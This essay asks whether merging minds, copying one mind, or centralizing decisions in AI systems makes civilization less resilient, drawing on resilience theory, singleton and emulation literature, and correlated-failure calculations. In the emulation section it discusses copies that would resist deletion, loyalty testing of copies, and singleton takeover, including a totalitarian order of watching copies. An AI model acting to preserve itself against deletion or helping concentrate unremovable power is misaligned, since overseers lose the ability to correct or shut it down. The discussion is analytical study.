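# Does merging minds or centralizing cognition make civilization less resilient?

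## The question and the argument behind it

Civilizations have always had many decision-makers. States, firms, hospitals and households act on their own judgement, and when some go badly wrong, others usually carry on. The number of decision-makers could fall if a few AI systems took over decisions that millions of people now make, if copies of a single mind did the work of many different ones, or if people linked their minds so closely that they no longer decided separately. One worry is that civilization would then lose the redundancy and variety that let it survive shocks. An opposing worry is that any independent decision-maker can start a war or release a pathogen, so a world with fewer of them might be safer.

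Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all act on the advice of one AI system. The advice is usually better than what doctors and officials used to decide on their own. But a flaw in the system causes it to classify a new epidemic as ordinary influenza for the first few weeks. Hospitals order no extra oxygen, the health ministry issues no warning, and banks keep lending to restaurants that will close within a month. A doctor who doubts the classification can call another hospital for a second opinion, but will get the same answer because that hospital uses the same system.

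No country is in that position, though parts of the economy have moved towards it. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that relying heavily on a few outside providers adds to operational risk for firms and public authorities. Banks and asset managers use AI to score credit, detect fraud and manage portfolios. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), ECB researchers found that the same technology can expose them to shared risks even where they use it for different tasks. The dependence was far from total, since only about 20% of EU enterprises used any AI technology in 2025.

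Suppose the members of a community link their minds, by implants or some later technique, so that each has the memories and knowledge of all. They have become a merged mind, which forms when previously separate minds link so closely that they share knowledge, goals or experience. Nobody in it misunderstands anybody else, and a skill outlives the person who learned it. But if one member wrongly believes that the water supply is safe, everyone may believe it within the hour, and there may be nobody left with a separate reason to test the water.

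People in both cases have gained something valuable. Whether they have become less resilient as a result depends partly on which of the several meanings of "resilience" is used.

### Resilience, robustness and durability

A civilization's resilience is its ability to survive a shock, keep or recover what matters in it, and correct its mistakes. Robustness is the narrower ability to keep working unchanged through a shock. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, defines it similarly, as how far a system functions correctly when it meets invalid inputs or stressful conditions. For example, a sea wall is robust against water up to the height of its top. A fishing village whose people rebuild on higher ground after a flood is resilient but was not robust.

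The meaning of "resilience" varies widely between fields. The ecologist Levin (2018), in *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems*, notes that some writers use "resilience" only for recovery and give "robustness" the wider meaning, while others use "resilience" for both resisting a disturbance and recovering from it. Engineers often define it more broadly still. *Resilience*, from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, uses the term to cover anticipating, absorbing, adapting to and recovering from a disruption.

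Much of this vocabulary goes back to another ecologist, C. S. Holling, who thought his colleagues had conflated two properties. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling 1973) defines stability as a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. The paper defines resilience as the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. Holling later treated both properties as kinds of resilience. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling 1996) uses "engineering resilience" for resistance to disturbance and speed of return near an equilibrium, and "ecological resilience" for the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system.

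He illustrated the difference with a ball resting in a hollow. Steep sides bring the ball back quickly after a push, but how hard a push it can take before it rolls into the next valley and stays there depends on the distance to the rim.

Holling's main example was the spruce-fir forests of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the trees, is very rare for decades at a time. When mature fir is plentiful and several unusually dry years come in a row, its numbers explode and it destroys much of the mature balsam fir. Spruce and birch, which the fir had been crowding out, can then grow, young fir comes up thickly, and the cycle starts again. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest was very unstable, yet the trees, the budworm and its predators had all persisted, in his view because of these swings in their numbers.

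In the 1950s and 1960s forest managers tried to stop the swings by spraying insecticide. For a while fewer trees died, and the pulp industry built more mills. But moderate infestation continued, the half-protected foliage became more uniform over larger areas, and the forest grew more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before it. In the late 1970s an inventory in New Brunswick showed that there would not be enough timber for the existing mills. Holling wrote of this and similar cases that "short-term success in stabilizing production leads to long-term surprise."

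The forest shows that a system can recover quickly from small shocks without being able to withstand large ones, although it doesn't prove anything about governments or minds. The country with the single AI adviser could have the same weakness. The AI might reroute supplies within minutes of a power cut, where twenty agencies would have argued for a week. But years of handling small shocks smoothly wouldn't show how large a shock the country could withstand, and might even hide a decline, as the spraying did in the forest.

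A claim about resilience is also incomplete unless it specifies resilience "of what to what", a phrase from the subtitle of *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001). This means specifying the system, the state to be preserved, the disturbance, and the period of time. The paper uses the iron axe to show why the period matters. Axes probably helped early farming societies last, because farmers could clear more forest and grow more food. Past some threshold of clearing, though, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, so what had made earlier generations more secure harmed later ones. The kind of disturbance matters just as much. Levin borrowed the phrase "robust, yet fragile" from Carlson and Doyle to describe systems that cope with the disturbances that shaped them but break under new ones. A centralized civilization might handle earthquakes very well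 but be unable to cope with a flaw in its own centre.

Specifying what should be resilient causes the most trouble. Carpenter and colleagues remarked that resilience can be desirable or undesirable, and that polluted water supplies and dictatorships "can be highly resilient". This is correct on their definition, and if only persistence counts, a tyranny that nothing can remove is perfectly resilient. Most people who worry about the resilience of civilization would not accept that, because they also want to preserve the chance of removing tyrants. A system that merely lasts is better described as "durable".

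Resilience can refer to three different abilities. A civilization may survive a shock, in that people and some of their institutions are still there afterward. It may recover, so that people again have what they valued before. And it may correct its mistakes, including mistakes about what was worth valuing. The unremovable tyranny survives, and may recover quite efficiently from floods and famines, but its subjects cannot correct it. There is precedent for treating the power to correct as part of resilience, since Carpenter and colleagues listed the capacity to learn and adapt among its properties. But if the definition includes that power, somebody who cares only that humanity goes on existing could still find a permanent, mediocre world government resilient enough, and would then be disagreeing with its critics about what the word means. It is better to ask which of the three abilities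 each arrangement helps and which it harms.

### Spare parts and how they fail

A hospital that needs one generator and owns two has redundancy, which means having more units able to do a job than the job needs. If both generators are the same model and run on diesel from the same tank, the hospital has redundancy without diversity. Diversity means that units differ in make-up, method, information or values, and the hospital would gain some by replacing one generator with batteries. If it keeps the two diesel generators and the fuel is contaminated, both stop on the same night. This is correlated failure, in which units fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The contaminated fuel is the shared cause, a single event or flaw that makes several units fail at once. Probability theory describes how much protection is left when causes are partly shared.

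Redundancy and diversity often work best together. Warm-blooded animals keep their body temperature within a narrow range, close to the level that would kill them. Holling saw this as a puzzle for his own view that tight control eventually makes a system brittle. His explanation was that five different mechanisms regulate temperature, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat generation. None is especially efficient, but each works over a somewhat different range of conditions and the ranges overlap, so a weakness in one isn't necessarily a weakness in the others. Both sides of the question can use this example. It suggests that a tightly unified system can do very well for a very long time, and also that it may do so by having several different parts.

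Centralization means moving decisions from many units to one or a few, as when twenty regional blood banks hand their ordering to a national office. This does not by itself make anything uniform, since the office may order differently for each region. Uniformity can arise without centralization. If twenty independent blood banks all buy the same forecasting program, they become a monoculture, a population whose members are all of one kind, though each bank still makes its own decisions. If they used five or six unrelated programs, they would be a polyculture, a population whose members are of several kinds.

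At the largest scale, the contrast is between a singleton and a multipolar world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic whose laws no member state could defy would be a singleton. A multipolar world, such as the present one of rival nuclear states, has several top-level powers, none of which can control the rest.

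Bostrom's term "singleton" covers much more than the dictator people tend to imagine. A singleton may be a democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and the machine might only enforce a few background conditions, almost unnoticed by the people living under it. He even counted the case in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same values, although nobody governs them. His definition specifies how many agencies there are at the top, but not how much variety there is underneath. A federal world republic full of quarrelling provinces is a singleton, and so is a planet of people who agree about everything. This makes it hard to argue quickly from the definition that a singleton would be more or less resilient.

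### The argument

With these terms the worry can take the form of an argument.

1. A civilization is resilient if, after a shock, some of its parts survive, notice what went wrong and rebuild.
2. That needs several parts that do not all fail from the same causes.
3. Merging minds or centralizing decisions makes the parts fewer or more alike.
4. Nothing gained in exchange makes up for this.

Therefore merging or centralizing reduces resilience.

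Premise 1 is nearly a definition, and few people would dispute it as it stands, but the conclusion needs slightly more. If a civilization could be so strong that no shock ever broke any essential part of it, it would need neither survivors to rebuild it nor spare parts. Anyone making the argument must therefore read the "if" as "only if", or else deny that anything could be that strong. Denying it seems easier. Builders can strengthen a structure against the shocks they have thought of, but the "robust, yet fragile" systems suggest that it can still be vulnerable to others.

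The words "fewer or more alike" in premise 3 cover two different risks, and people who study AI in business and finance draw much the same distinction. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that the researchers distinguished concentration risk, where many firms depend on the same provider, from correlation risk, where separate systems respond or fail in similar ways. Under correlation risk, two firms with different products can make the same bad decision while all their systems keep running. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) ranks the features of AI that could worsen dangers to the whole financial system. The study, written for the European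 Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for such dangers, puts the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, the small number of providers second and the similarity of models third. These are informed judgements about where firms are exposed. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

Premise 4 makes the strongest claim. Without it, the other three show only that merging has a drawback, which a sensible advocate of merging could accept. Bostrom, for example, accepted that a singleton concentrates risk but still thought a good one could solve coordination problems that a divided world might never solve.

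A critic of premise 2 would have to show that a single mind or institution, with nothing outside it, can find and repair its own errors about as reliably as separate ones find each other's. A critic of premise 3 need only show that a merged mind or central authority can contain parts that judge differently and fail separately, as Bostrom supposed when he allowed a singleton "an enormous variety of independent agents". A critic of premise 4 would have to show that the dangers merging removes, such as arms races that no single state can safely leave, are greater than those it adds.

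## Merging, copying, central control and convergence

Premise 3 groups together changes that have little in common. People can link their minds, an organization can run a million copies of one mind, or a government can put millions of different minds under one decision-maker. People can also come to think alike without linking their minds or obeying anyone. Any of these would make the parts of a civilization "fewer or more alike", but the losses differ. A town that replaces its twelve-member council with a mayor has fewer decision-makers, though its residents disagree as much as before and can still move away. If the councillors instead all rely on the same newspaper, the town still has twelve decision-makers, but their errors are no longer independent. In other cases people's values become less varied, or those who want to leave no longer can.

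### Linking minds

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) called a merged mind a "coalescence". Physical or software connections join the brains, which begin to communicate as if they were parts of one brain. Eventually each mind can recall anything that the others can consciously recall. The minds in a light coalescence exchange information only occasionally, while those in a full one may share a single stream of conscious thought, as the two halves of an ordinary brain normally do.

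People might want to merge minds for practical reasons. An economist who merged with a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Members of a group often leave work to one another, and merging could remove the temptation to do so by giving each member the same desires as the group.

Sotala and Valpola considered three ways to merge minds. The first joins brains directly. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres between the two hemispheres, each hemisphere seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Joining two brains might conversely produce one mind, though it would probably take millions of connections, and the merged mind would have only one focus of attention. The second way uses an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would grow together with it over months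 or years. People could then connect their exocortices, which might support several streams of thought that all draw on one memory. The third way is to upload people's minds, running them as software, and then connect them. If Albert and Bob are uploads on the same computer, joining a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's might be much like joining two neurons in Albert's.

How much independence the members lose depends on how fully they merge. Two people who exchange memories once a week still spend the rest of the week noticing different things and drawing their own conclusions. Brains that share a single stream of thought follow one line of reasoning, which can go wrong however many brains there are. Linked exocortices fall between these cases because their streams of thought could reach different conclusions, but one false memory might mislead them all. Sotala and Valpola also imagined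 a standard interface that would let strangers link immediately, as a common language lets them talk. If most people used it, a fault in the interface could affect millions who had never linked with each other.

Many people would refuse to merge because the process might injure them, or because they might want to keep their secrets or their separate identity. Others might agree and regret it. In one example from Sotala and Valpola's paper, two minds merge to promote communism, study it further, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They may then wish to split, but Sotala and Valpola left open whether merged minds can split, and whether splitting after a certain stage would cause serious damage.

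Mistrust is the barrier to merging that matters most for resilience. An enemy could create a flawed mind specifically to join a particular coalescence. It might carry false information or hidden values, or have a defect that stops the merged mind from working properly. It could also put a falsehood among everyone's memories, where it might look like something they had learned themselves. In an ordinary alliance, by contrast, the allies can compare a spy's false reports with what they already know.

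These barriers may not keep mergers rare. An upload that earns enough to rent computing power can copy itself, so small advantages multiply. If the best worker in a field were a tenth of a percent better than the second best and didn't mind being copied, every employer might choose the best one, who could end up with millions of times as many copies. Minds that didn't care about keeping a separate identity might gain a similar advantage by merging, and Sotala and Valpola suggested that such "coalescence-ready" uploads could come to dominate. Few minds would then want to leave, so nobody would need to forbid it. This prediction depends on uploads, cheap copying and real advantages from merging, but it gives a reason to doubt that a preference for independence would last without protection.

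Merging need not make values uniform, however. Sotala and Valpola thought that minds with different aims might merge as a kind of trade, with the new mind pursuing both sets of aims. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge with one devoted to Sweden's, because helping both countries at once is fairly easy. The merged mind would have more varied aims than either original mind, but there would be one fewer decision-maker to act on them.

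The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen thought that closely merged societies could be good places to live. Their paper, *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, placed such societies on two axes. Rational unity is the degree to which a group forms a single rational agent, with common beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Phenomenological unity is the degree to which its members have the same experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity and almost no phenomenological unity. A grandmother who watches a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes has some phenomenological unity with the parent, even if they agree about nothing else.

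Rational unity seems the greater threat to resilience because people who deliberate as one have no second judgement to consult. A second judgement of the same evidence is often useful, and people who see the same thing can still judge it differently if they deliberate separately.

Danaher and Petersen answered three objections, none of which concerns whether a hivemind would survive a shock or notice its own mistakes. The first is that people cannot easily give up individualism, and the second is that nobody can properly consent to joining. The third, which comes closest to addressing resilience, is historical: communist regimes, which put the group above the individual, caused great suffering, mismanaged their economies and let innovation stagnate. Danaher and Petersen replied that those regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, and that they may have failed because the technology for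 real unity did not exist. This answers the charge of cruelty better than the charge of stagnation. If innovation stalled because nobody could try what the planners disliked, a closer union of beliefs and intentions might make the problem worse.

Some of their other remarks do help. They wanted people to keep enough individuality to be free to withdraw, and advised trying moderate degrees of merger before any irreversible step. They also noted that companies can long outlive their founders, so joining a collective might be a practical way to live longer. They counted any merging of two or more individuals as a hivemind society, so defending hiveminds does not amount to defending a single hivemind for a whole civilization. A civilization could contain thousands of them, each with outsiders who might notice its errors.

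The freedom to withdraw may be hard to preserve. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu listed eight factors that affect how far two minds have merged, including how long the link lasts, how quickly the merger happens and how much control each person keeps over what they share. A "singular duo", at one extreme, is two people who have become a single new psychology. A "harmonized pair" share some thoughts and emotions but remain distinct people. Even in a partial merger, one mind might come to dominate what the two do and say, so that one person decides for both while they still seem to decide separately.

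Before merging, a person could sign an advance directive stating that the link must end if it changes her core values. But once her values have changed, she may no longer want the link to end, and Zohny and Savulescu concluded that such directives are poorly suited to these cases. So even if a community keeps a working way to end the link, its members might never use it.

Members of a merged group might not know that they belong to one. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which three monkeys jointly steered a marker with their brain signals. The marker could move along three axes, and each monkey controlled two of them. When it reached the right place, all three got a treat. They solved the task without knowing that the others existed. People linked in a similar way might find it hard to tell whose error had misled the group, which would make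 the error harder to correct.

### How far brain links have come

Lyreskog and colleagues suggested that present technology gives us "connected" minds rather than "collective" ones, and recent work supports this. The best-known link between several human brains is still BrainNet, from 2019. Two people watched a game like Tetris while a computer read their brain waves to tell whether each wanted to rotate a falling block. The computer sent only a yes or no from each of them over the internet to a third person, who could not see the screen and received the messages as magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain. The third person then decided what to do with the block. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, from December 2025, still cited this work as the proof of concept, and *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January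 2026, described it as a new stage in cooperation between brains.

In a 2025 experiment, a paralysed person with a brain implant moved another person's hand and felt objects through it. *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch* reports that the implanted participant, while blindfolded, could tell objects of different softness apart with 64% accuracy. With a second partner, whose arm was impaired, the pair successfully poured from a bottle 94% of the time. But the signals that moved the partners' arms went to their muscles, and in one case also to the spinal cord, and neither partner received anyone's thoughts.

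Implants that connect one brain to a machine are advancing faster. In March 2026, China approved the first invasive system for clinical use (Chu, 2026, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*). That month, Smithsonian magazine described two people with paralysis who typed using implants with 128 and 384 electrodes. Coalescence would probably need millions of connections. Long-term safety is also uncertain, because patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term monitoring is incomplete (Tu, 2026, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*).

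Sotala and Valpola thought the problem of direct connection was "merely one of scaling up" and improving existing techniques. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya (2026) argued that more channels will not be enough, comparing them to extra USB ports, which don't make a computer's processor faster. He proposed an external module that would do some of the brain's computing, similar to the exocortex. He also suggested connecting patients who already have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment, to test whether a shared module helps them with a joint task. That experiment is still only a proposal, and close mergers of human minds remain a distant prospect.

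### Copying one mind

Copies of a mind can think alike without communicating because they start out the same. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered what would happen if software could imitate particular human brains well enough to do their work. He argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, somewhat as bees do for a colony.

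Shulman argued that the owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and find the state in which it was most rested and alert. For each short job, the owner would start a fresh copy from that state and delete it when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. Some people may already have the outlook this requires. In a 2009 survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

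The same method would produce workers with known loyalties. Testers could put a saved emulation through staged situations and inspect its software until they trusted it, and each new copy would start with the same motives. Because experience might gradually change those motives, the copies would agree to be deleted before that could happen.

Competing owners would keep making copies until wages fell to roughly the cost of running a copy. Even a modest advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for computing power. A country could ban the copying, but Shulman thought an economy that allowed it might double in size within weeks, so a country without a ban could soon overpower its neighbours.

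His military example involved two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. In a population of ordinary individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the same loss much as it treats its daily deletions, and replace the dead with new copies run on hardware built from the spoils of war.

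If resilience means surviving and recovering, the superorganism is extremely resilient. But its ability to recover makes the first strike tempting, and the other power does not recover. Making one part of civilization more resilient can therefore put the whole in greater danger.

Frequent resets also have mixed effects. If an enemy deceives a copy, the next reset may remove the deception. But if the saved state contains a blind spot, every fresh copy will have it, and a copy that discovers the flaw may be deleted before anyone learns of the discovery. Shulman noted that owners could take new snapshots after a copy had learned something, or teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep the best, though they would then delete the rest, including copies that might have done better in untested conditions.

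Shulman concluded that superorganisms could both increase and reduce risk. They would make a singleton easier to form, which increases the danger of one with terrible values. There could be a loyal copy watching each resident, and such a force could uphold either a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". But a singleton could also stop a race in which rival groups adopt risky changes to their own software because their competitors have. Superorganisms that distrusted each other could also enforce treaties through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The teams would regularly reset these copies so that none took military secrets home.

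The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that both evolution and human organizations achieve strong agreement on values at small scales, such as a brain or a team, but much less in a nation. Finding and removing value differences across a large system may be expensive. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, while a single generalist version may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A society that allowed only brief copies of one emulation would therefore innovate less. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could even agree to terms for its copies before they existed, including that each must end when it can no longer pay to keep running. On this view, emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than people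 do, but there is no particular reason to expect one the size of a civilization.

Hanson's reply weakens the prediction that one superorganism would take over, but it gives much less reason to think that copying preserves independent errors. He expected all the workers doing some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. Sotala and Valpola mention his earlier scenario in which copies of a single upload fill much of a profession such as contract law. Those lawyers could own property, compete for clients and owe nothing to any superorganism, yet still all misread the same clause.

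The closest present case is an AI model that runs as many instances at once. Each instance starts from the same trained network, does its work and ends, much like Shulman's brief copies, but this doesn't depend on its loyalty. A company can give instances different instructions and have some check the work of others. The instances still share any flaws from training, and even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

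### Central control and convergence

Central control can leave the minds under it almost unchanged. If a national ministry orders twenty regional engineers to build the same kind of dam, several of them may think the design is unsafe. They can't act on that judgement, but the ministry can still learn about it by asking them. If it asked a million copies of one engineer instead, it might hear no doubts, because the copies would tend to judge the design the same way.

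Linking minds can lead to central control without anyone giving orders. Lyreskog and colleagues described a network of a thousand people in which a handful receive all the information and the rest receive only some of it. The handful would be in a good position to decide for everyone, and the others might not have enough information to object.

People can converge on the same values without having their minds linked or being ruled centrally. Bostrom counted a world of shared values as a singleton because he treated the values, together with everyone who held them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. He also described how a single moral code might spread across the world. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, then staying outside becomes a disadvantage once enough people follow it and can check who else does. Eventually everyone may join out of self-interest. If the code is also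 detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, the world has then become a singleton.

The moral code is a more convincing example of a singleton than shared values alone, because it at least comes with a way to reward followers. Hanson noted in his reply to Shulman that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. Two fire brigades may both want to save a house and still block each other's trucks. A singleton must be able to stop challenges to its order, and a planet of people who agreed about what matters but had no means of acting together might be unable to do so.

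What people converge on also matters. Two doctors who share the aim of saving a patient can disagree about the diagnosis and correct each other. They are less likely to correct a mistake in the aim itself. If they had different aims but used the same faulty blood test, they would still make the same errors.

### Four cases

The table applies the distinctions to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Separate deciders | Independent errors | Variety of values | Ability to leave |
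|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible link between two people | Two, unless one dominates | Fewer while the link is on | May narrow over time | Yes, if they still want to |
| A million copies on separate continents | A million | Few, where the original had a flaw | Very little at first | Possible, but few may wish to |
| Federation with one army | Many, but only one on the use of force | Many in civil matters, few in defence | Can stay wide | Only if the army permits it |
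| Rival firms using one AI model | As many as before | Few, where they follow the model | As wide as before | Yes, at the cost of switching |

Premise 3 holds in some respect for every row, but no single remedy would help in all the cases. Adding more deciders would not help the million copies, and guaranteeing a right to leave would do little for firms that already have one.

The linked pair gain some protection against local damage. If one of them has a stroke, the other may still hold memories that would have been lost. How many depends on the type of link. Sotala and Valpola expected that two directly joined brains would lose access to each other's knowledge on separation, whereas a shared exocortex could preserve it. However, a delusion in one may also spread to the other. These effects matter little for civilization as a whole, since billions of people remain outside the link.

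The million copies gain much more from being spread out. An earthquake, a war or a failed power grid might destroy every copy on one continent and leave the rest unharmed, so their skills would be far safer than those of one expert in one city. But distance protects the copies only from local threats. If the original tended to trust any message that seemed to come from a former teacher, the copies would too, and an attacker who discovered this in Brazil could exploit it the same afternoon in Kenya and Japan.

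The federation's provinces can no longer fight each other, and a province whose barracks flood can call on troops from the next. But a coup in the high command affects every province at once. The provinces can still try different school and tax policies and learn from the results, so they have lost independence only over their armed forces, where mistakes can kill the most people.

Rival insurers can make the same mistake without merging if they all rely on the same model. If the model underestimates the risk of flooding, they may all charge too little to insure the same coast. A firm that used its own judgement instead could survive a flood that ruins the others, but until then it may earn less than they do every year, because the model is usually right.

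## Redundancy, diversification and shared causes of failure

The rival insurers don't satisfy premise 2, because one misjudged flood can ruin them all. A few calculations show how much safety separate parts add and how much of it a single shared cause of failure removes.

### Ten regions

Suppose each of n units has probability p of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n units fail is pⁿ. For example, two independent generators that each have a 1-in-20 chance of failing during a power cut will both fail in about one power cut out of 400.

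Suppose a civilization has ten regions, each with a 10% chance of ruin over the next century. If the regions govern themselves and fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a single authority governs them all, and its mistakes ruin either every region or none, that chance is 10%. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such centuries, is one region in both cases. The separate regions have ten 10% chances of losing one region, and the unified civilization has one 10% chance of losing ten.

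The average loss is the same under both arrangements, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The unified civilization has a 90% chance of losing nothing, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for ten separate regions. But separation makes total loss almost impossible.

This is a good trade if total loss cannot be undone. People from one surviving region can resettle the other nine, but nobody can resettle them if all ten are in ruins. The expected loss doesn't reflect this difference because it counts ten lost regions as exactly ten times as bad as one.

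The difference grows over time. Suppose survivors always rebuild the ruined regions before the next century begins. Over ten centuries, the separate regions have about a one-in-a-billion chance of ever being lost together, while the unified civilization has a 65% chance of being lost. Separation helps less if survivors can't rebuild. It would still cut the chance of total loss over ten centuries from 65% to 1.4%, but the expected number of regions left would be about 3.5 with or without it.

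The example assumes that unification leaves the risk of ruin at 10%. A central authority might lower it, for instance by sending grain from a region with a good harvest to one with a famine. If the risk fell to 2%, the expected loss would drop from one region to a fifth of a region, but there would still be a 2% chance of losing everything. People would then have to decide how many regional disasters they would accept to avoid losing every region at once.

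The example also assumes that one surviving region is enough to rebuild from. If rebuilding takes at least three, the chance that too few survive rises to about one in 2.7 million, and if it takes five, to about one in 7,000. If the failure of any one of the ten were enough for disaster, the chance of disaster would be 65%, and separation would be the more dangerous choice.

### A shared cause

Independence does most of the work in this calculation, and real regions are never fully independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an epidemic that would ruin every region. Call this probability c. All ten regions are lost if the epidemic comes, or if it doesn't come and all ten fail separately:

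c + (1 − c)pⁿ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 1%

The epidemic raises each region's own risk only from 10% to 10.9%, but it makes total loss a hundred million times as likely. Adding more regions barely helps. The chance of total loss is about 2% with two regions, 1.1% with three, and 1% with ten or a thousand. Halving the chance of the epidemic would halve the chance of total loss.

A shared cause of failure also weakens the case against unification. When the regions were independent, a central authority would have had to get its own risk of ruin below one in ten billion to match them, and nobody could credibly promise that. Once the epidemic has a 1% chance of ruining every region together, the authority only has to get below 1%. Its risk would include the epidemic as well as its own mistakes, but an authority that could close every border on the same day might manage the epidemic better than ten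 governments could. Defenders of separation therefore have a strong reason to remove shared causes of failure.

Nuclear power plants rely on spare pumps, valves and generators, and their engineers have dealt for decades with the problem of spare parts failing together from a shared cause, which they call "common-cause failure". The parts may have the same design, manufacturer or maintenance crew. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), such failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

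Nuclear plant operators have often argued that a failure was independent because the spare equipment worked when tested afterwards, or because its springs and contacts differed from those in the failed unit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept a successful test as proof. It looks for a broader cause, such as a poor maintenance procedure that let one generator fail and could let a different generator fail next month. Similarly, differences in constitution and language won't protect the ten regions' water supplies if all their water engineers learned from the same mistaken textbook.

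Plant records have been used to estimate how often a failure in a group of identical components involves more than one of them. For motor-driven pumps in groups of two, about 1.1% of failures to start involved both pumps, according to estimates described in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The share was higher for some causes, at about 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or heat.

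Suppose that each pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the pumps were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. With shared causes, at least one pump would still fail about twice in a thousand attempts, but about 1% of those failures would involve both. Both pumps would therefore fail roughly twice in 100,000 attempts, about twenty times as often as if they were independent. The second pump is still well worth having, because without it the plant would lose its pumping once in a thousand attempts.

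Failures from a shared cause can also become rarer. Ma and colleagues reported that American plants had 32.8 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Failures of a whole group of components dropped from five a year to one every two years. The plants kept their spare equipment throughout, so a system can keep its redundancy while its parts become less likely to fail together.

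### Correlation and the value of another unit

A cause that ruins everything at once is an extreme case. More often, units only tend to do badly at the same time, as two shops on one street do when the road is closed. The standard tools for analyzing this tendency come from investing.

Investors had long known not to put all their money into one company, but *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) gave them a way to calculate how much spreading it helps. Markowitz proposed that investors should want a high expected return and a low variance, which is the average squared difference between the actual return and the expected one. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return.

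Markowitz rejected the earlier view that an investor could make the risk almost disappear by holding enough different shares, because good and bad luck would cancel out. He argued that returns are "too intercorrelated" for that. He pointed out that a portfolio of sixty railway companies is less diversified than the same amount of money spread over railways, mines, utilities and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly together.

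A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n units has a result with variance σ², where the standard deviation σ is the typical size of a deviation from the average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two units' results, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. The covariance of two results, which is the average product of their deviations, is then ρσ².

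The variance of a sum is the sum of all the units' own variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. There are n variances of σ² each. There are also n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, because every pair counts twice, once in each order. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

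As the number of units grows, the term divided by n shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit the "law of the average covariance". Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured such a limit among AI models making trading decisions.

The formula also gives an effective number of units, which is how many independent units would have an average with the same variance. For n independent units the variance of the average is σ²/n, so the effective number is

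n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 100 units with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent units is 100/50.5, or about 2. The average estimate of 100 experts whose errors were that correlated would be no steadier than the average of two experts whose errors were independent.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
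| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

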